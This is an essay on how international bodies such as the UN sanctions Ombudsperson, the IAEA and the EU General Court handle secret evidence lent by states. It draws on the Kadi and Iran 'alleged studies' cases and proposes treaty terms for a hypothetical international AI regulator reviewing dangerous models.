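To dispute whether the test's questions measure danger, the developer needs something like the technical gist, along with the regulator's reasons for thinking that they do. The regulator may be unable to supply these if the testing firm owns the scoring rule. Before buying the test, the regulator should therefore require the firm to let affected parties see the scoring rule and to let their experts examine the software in a confidentiality ring. If no firm accepts those terms, the regulator can write its own scoring rule, which may be less sophisticated but which the developer can dispute.

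## Can an international body decide on secrets that states lend it?

A regulator that buys a test can refuse terms that would stop affected parties from examining the test. An international body is often in a weaker position because it has no intelligence service of its own. States can lend it a secret on whatever conditions they like, or withhold it.

Suppose the invented regulator belonged to an international organisation and refused the developer's model because of tests that one member state's intelligence service had run on a stolen copy. The state showed the results to two officials on condition that they took no copies and told nobody else. If the developer appeals, the organisation can't decide to release the results, since they belong to the state. It may not even be able to show them to its own scientists or to the government of the developer's country.

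Under a principle that officials call originator control, whoever produced a piece of information decides who else may see it. Governments and international bodies often exchange secrets under agreements based on this principle, and the Council of the European Union's *Exchange of EU classified information (EUCI) with third States and international organisations* (2019) lists the EU's own. US rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, presume that any unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security. States have good reason to be strict, because a government that leaked a partner's secrets would soon receive fewer. But the principle also lets a state that makes an accusation decide how much of the evidence anyone else may check.

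### Listed without reasons

In 1999 the UN Security Council began freezing assets linked to the Taliban, and it soon extended the freeze to Al-Qaida. A committee of representatives from the Council's 15 members kept the list of targets. Any state could propose a name, and in the early years members had only 48 hours to object. The committee didn't give listed people its reasons. Anyone who wanted to get off the list had to persuade a government to take up the case.

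The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, in October 2001, and the EU froze his money two days later. He sued in the EU courts because nobody had shown him any evidence. EU institutions replied that they had only done what the Security Council required. In September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the institutions must respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a UN decision. The judges accepted that a warning would have let Kadi move his money before the freeze, but said the EU should have told him the grounds afterwards. They gave the EU three months to correct this.

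The European Commission obtained the UN committee's short summary of reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the second listing in 2010. According to Carter-Ruck (2013), the law firm that represented Kadi, the court thought most of the summary was too vague. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that the court also regarded the Commission's consultation as superficial because Kadi had received only the summary. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with 13 member states supporting them.

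In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi again, but on different grounds. The judges compared each reason in the UN's summary with Kadi's reply and found that no evidence substantiated any of them. For example, the summary linked him to a bank in Sarajevo where people "may have" planned an attack on an American facility. It also claimed that his Albanian companies had passed money to extremists, without naming the companies or the extremists. The court didn't blame the Commission for withholding evidence, because the Commission had none beyond the summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

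The judgment requires judges in later cases to disregard a reason if the material before them is insufficient to support it, Courthouse News reports. The court accepted that security may sometimes prevent disclosure to the affected party. Judges can then read the evidence themselves, decide whether it has to be secret, and allow for the party's inability to answer it. But an institution that received only a state's conclusion has no evidence to give them, even in private.

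By the time Kadi won, the UN committee had removed him from its list. It did so in October 2012, after a review by an official called the Ombudsperson.

### An official who may read the file

The Security Council created the Ombudsperson's office in December 2009, partly in response to the 2008 judgment. The office handles only the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on other UN lists apply through a separate Focal Point, according to the United Nations.

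According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, petitioners can deny the facts in the published summary, argue that those facts don't link them to either group, or show that they have since cut ties. The case of Lionel Dumont, whom the committee removed from the list in 2025, shows how long the process takes.

| Step | What happens | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | The Ombudsperson accepts the request and sends it to the committee | December 28, 2023 |
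| Gathering information | The Ombudsperson asks states for facts and documents | Ended June 28, 2024 |
| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner or a lawyer, then writes a report with a recommendation | Report sent October 28, 2024 |
| Committee | The Ombudsperson presents the report and answers members' questions | December 23, 2024 |
| Decision | The name comes off or stays on, and the petitioner gets a redacted report | Removed February 21, 2025; report sent March 19 |

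The Ombudsperson asks whether current information gives a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list, not whether the original listing was justified. A petitioner who wins therefore doesn't learn whether the committee was right to freeze his money years earlier.

At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments, and any committee member could block a removal. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Ombudsperson for Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee* reports that resolutions of June 2011 greatly strengthened the office. A recommendation to remove a name now takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. In 2024 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

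The Ombudsperson also needs states to share the secret evidence. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, had a high-level security clearance from her work for the Canadian government. According to openparliament.ca, she told Canadian parliamentarians that she persuaded other states to share their information by promising to show it to no one, including her staff, the committee and the petitioner. This got her access to files that Kadi's judges never saw. But she had to judge the evidence alone, and committee members might vote on her recommendation without knowing everything it was based on.

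By March 2025 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had 22 agreements or arrangements for reading classified material. Its list, *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information*, includes Britain from 2011, France from 2012 and the United States from late 2015, but not Russia or China. Even with an arrangement, the state decides what to send, and the Ombudsperson must respect the state's confidentiality rules.

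States that stay silent can weaken their own case. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) states that once a petitioner gives an explanation, the states that want to keep the name on the sanctions list must answer it with more than the published summary. In the two cases that ended during the six months the report covers, seven states never replied to requests for information.

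Since a Security Council resolution of June 2024, petitioners have received the report, with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. This is an improvement, but the report arrives after the decision, so a petitioner can answer it only in a new request. The public still can't read the reports. The office has suggested publishing redacted versions in successful cases, but worries that states would then share less information.

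### Seventy-two requests granted

By March 28, 2025, the committee had decided 105 requests that completed the full process, granting 72 and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful requests removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. The UN Security Council (2025) told member states that another removal followed on June 9.

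Petitioners therefore succeeded in 69% of these cases, which suggests that the office is more than a formality. The figure doesn't show that 69% of the original listings were wrong, because some petitioners may have left Al-Qaida after they were listed. The office had accepted only 112 requests in its history, and it thinks this may be partly because many listed people don't know it exists.

The Ombudsperson's office is less independent than these results suggest. Malanjum (2023), in *Remarks of Ombudsperson*, complained that the UN hired him as a consultant on a series of contracts with no guarantee of renewal. Under UN guidelines, the political affairs department manages such consultants and evaluates their performance. The department also employed his two staff, whom he had no authority to manage, and his travel needed its approval. He stressed that nobody had ever tried to influence his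 decisions, but the arrangements protecting him were informal and depended on the goodwill of current officials.

The UN's cash crisis was a more immediate problem. Malanjum had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because the UN couldn't pay for the trip, and the committee gave him two extra months to complete the case. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave on October 1. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had reappointed him until February 2027. In his report, he gives no reason for resigning, but notes that his position had become less secure because his contract depended on budget approval.

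### The documents Iran couldn't keep

The UN committee accused individuals, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to use lent secrets in a dispute with a state. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described three Iranian projects: a process for making a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose cone that could have let it carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called these the "alleged studies".

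In August 2007 Iran called the allegations baseless but agreed to assess the documents once it received them, and the agency promised access to those it held. The lending states then limited what the agency could show Iran. In May 2008 the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Its staff had seen some other documents but never possessed them, so they couldn't show those to Iran.

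Iran replied that month with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forgeries. It argued that anyone can alter an electronic file, and that the papers lacked the stamps found on genuine secret documents. Iran accepted that some of the details were accurate but said the work they described was for conventional weapons or civilian purposes. It therefore knew enough to answer many of the allegations, but its own experts could not examine the files for forgery.

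Forgery was a reasonable concern. In 2003 the agency received copies of letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff soon found that the letters were fakes, partly because one bore the name of a minister who had left office years before. The staff could discover this because they had the letters and could compare them with public records.

The agency tried to corroborate the Iranian documents. By November 2011 it had more than a thousand pages from the original source and information from over ten states. It compared this material with its own inspection results, satellite images, purchasing records, statements by Iran, and interviews, including one with a foreign expert who had worked there. It reported that the technical content, names and dates were consistent, judged the information credible overall, and published a detailed annex on the suspected work.

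That was a careful check, but consistency can be misleading. A competent forger would include real names and dates. Ten states may also be repeating one report they shared with each other, and the agency couldn't always tell outsiders where each item came from.

The two sides never agreed on whether the process was fair. Iran objected to answering accusations based on documents it couldn't examine. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency until late 2009, partly agreed. He repeatedly urged states to let him share the documents, because the states' restrictions made detailed discussions with Iran harder. The United States and its allies thought Iran was using the complaint to avoid answering. They had some reason to think so, because Iran also refused to let inspectors interview the scientist the agency believed had led the work. Russia called the 2011 report politicised and said it contained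 little new.

In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and had continued some activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the learning of some technical skills. The agency also judged the green salt process technically flawed and inferior to what Iran already had. Its board then closed the matter as part of the nuclear deal, without ruling on whether the documents were genuine.

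Stronger evidence came after Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear files in 2018. Inspectors took samples at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found man-made uranium particles, which the agency said Iran hadn't credibly explained. Intelligence had helped them choose where to look, but the laboratory results didn't depend on trusting whoever had supplied it.

### Article 105

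Article 105 of the EU General Court's 2015 rules sets out a procedure for cases in which a government or EU institution wants to use evidence that the other side can't see. The court could apply it only from December 2016, once security rules for handling the material had taken effect.

1. The institution or state gives the court the secret material separately, with its reasons for secrecy. The court can also order it to produce such material.
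2. The judges decide whether the material is relevant and has to be secret. If they reject the claim of secrecy and the institution or state still refuses to disclose the material, they ignore it.
3. If it does have to be secret, the judges weigh the security risk against the other side's right to a fair hearing. They can order a summary, or let the other side's lawyers see the material if they give specific undertakings.
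4. If the judges can't safely disclose the material but consider it essential, they can still base their judgment on it. They must rely on it only as far as strictly necessary and take into account that the other side couldn't comment.

The third step gives judges more freedom than the British procedure, which doesn't let them weigh fairness against damage to national security. But Article 105 doesn't provide for a special advocate, so in the fourth step the judges have to find the weaknesses in the evidence themselves.

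No institution appears to have won a case this way, and the procedure seems to have gone unused for years after it became available. The Council mostly defends its sanctions with press reports and other public sources. National intelligence services may also be reluctant to send their files to a court in Luxembourg whose judges could order a summary.

The procedure could matter for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and ask a developer to restrict or recall one. It can fine developers that refuse. If the Commission based a recall on a secret test by a member state's intelligence service, the developer could challenge the recall in the General Court. The Commission would then have to persuade that service to show the judges the test, or defend the recall without it.

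### What an AI body would need

Outside the EU, international AI bodies have far less power. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 summarises research and can't inspect a model. The network of national AI testing institutes compares methods and runs joint tests, but can't force a developer or state to take part. An international body that could restrict models would therefore need a treaty. Its founders could borrow some rules from older bodies and improve on others. The last column of the table contains proposals.

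| What the treaty must settle | What existing bodies do | What an AI body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads lent evidence | The UN Ombudsperson, if the state agrees | Several cleared reviewers, including scientists; the body ignores evidence they can't read |
| What the accused party learns | The IAEA showed Iran some documents; the Ombudsperson releases a redacted report after the decision | A gist that the lending state approves before the body uses its evidence, early enough for a reply |
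| How the body checks the evidence | The IAEA compares sources and takes its own samples | A right to test the model, and to know whether two states are relying on one source |
| Who can lift a restriction | The UN committee; the General Court for EU measures | A panel on which neither the lending state nor the accused state has a vote |
| How reviewers stay independent | The Ombudsperson works on short consultant contracts | One fixed term, with a budget and staff that no member state controls |

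States would probably object that they can't promise a gist before they know what a case will involve, but they could agree in advance on what any gist must contain, such as the model version, the kind of danger and the test method. The Ombudsperson's office recommends settling the terms of sharing before a case begins, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate afterwards.

A harder objection is that strict rules would make states keep their secrets to themselves. The Ombudsperson's experience is mildly reassuring, because most of the states on the office's list, including the United States, made their arrangements for sharing confidential information after the Security Council strengthened the office's powers in 2011. But Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, had to promise that nobody else would see the files, and showing them to several reviewers would be riskier for the state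 that lent them. States might accept a small panel of reviewers they had vetted in advance, with one chosen by the accused party.

The body could also treat lent evidence as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. In the invented case, the intelligence service's test might justify a 30-day restriction while the organisation's own scientists tested the model on the same class of virus. If they found the same danger, the organisation could rely on its own results and describe them to the developer without the state's permission. Otherwise, the restriction would end unless the state let the reviewers see more.

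Inspectors could find uranium particles at Iranian sites many years after the work had stopped, but a developer can delete a model or retrain it in days. The treaty would therefore have to require the developer to preserve a copy of the model as soon as an investigation began, perhaps with a fingerprint of the kind secure enclaves use, so that the developer couldn't substitute a safer version.

The developer's government might also refuse to let the scientists in. The treaty could allow the organisation to count that refusal against the developer, since otherwise keeping them out would be the best defence. But the treaty would have to distinguish refusing access from failing to answer evidence that the developer has never seen. A developer with an innocent explanation may refuse to open a laboratory for bad reasons, but it can't be expected to rebut a document that the lending state has kept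 hidden.
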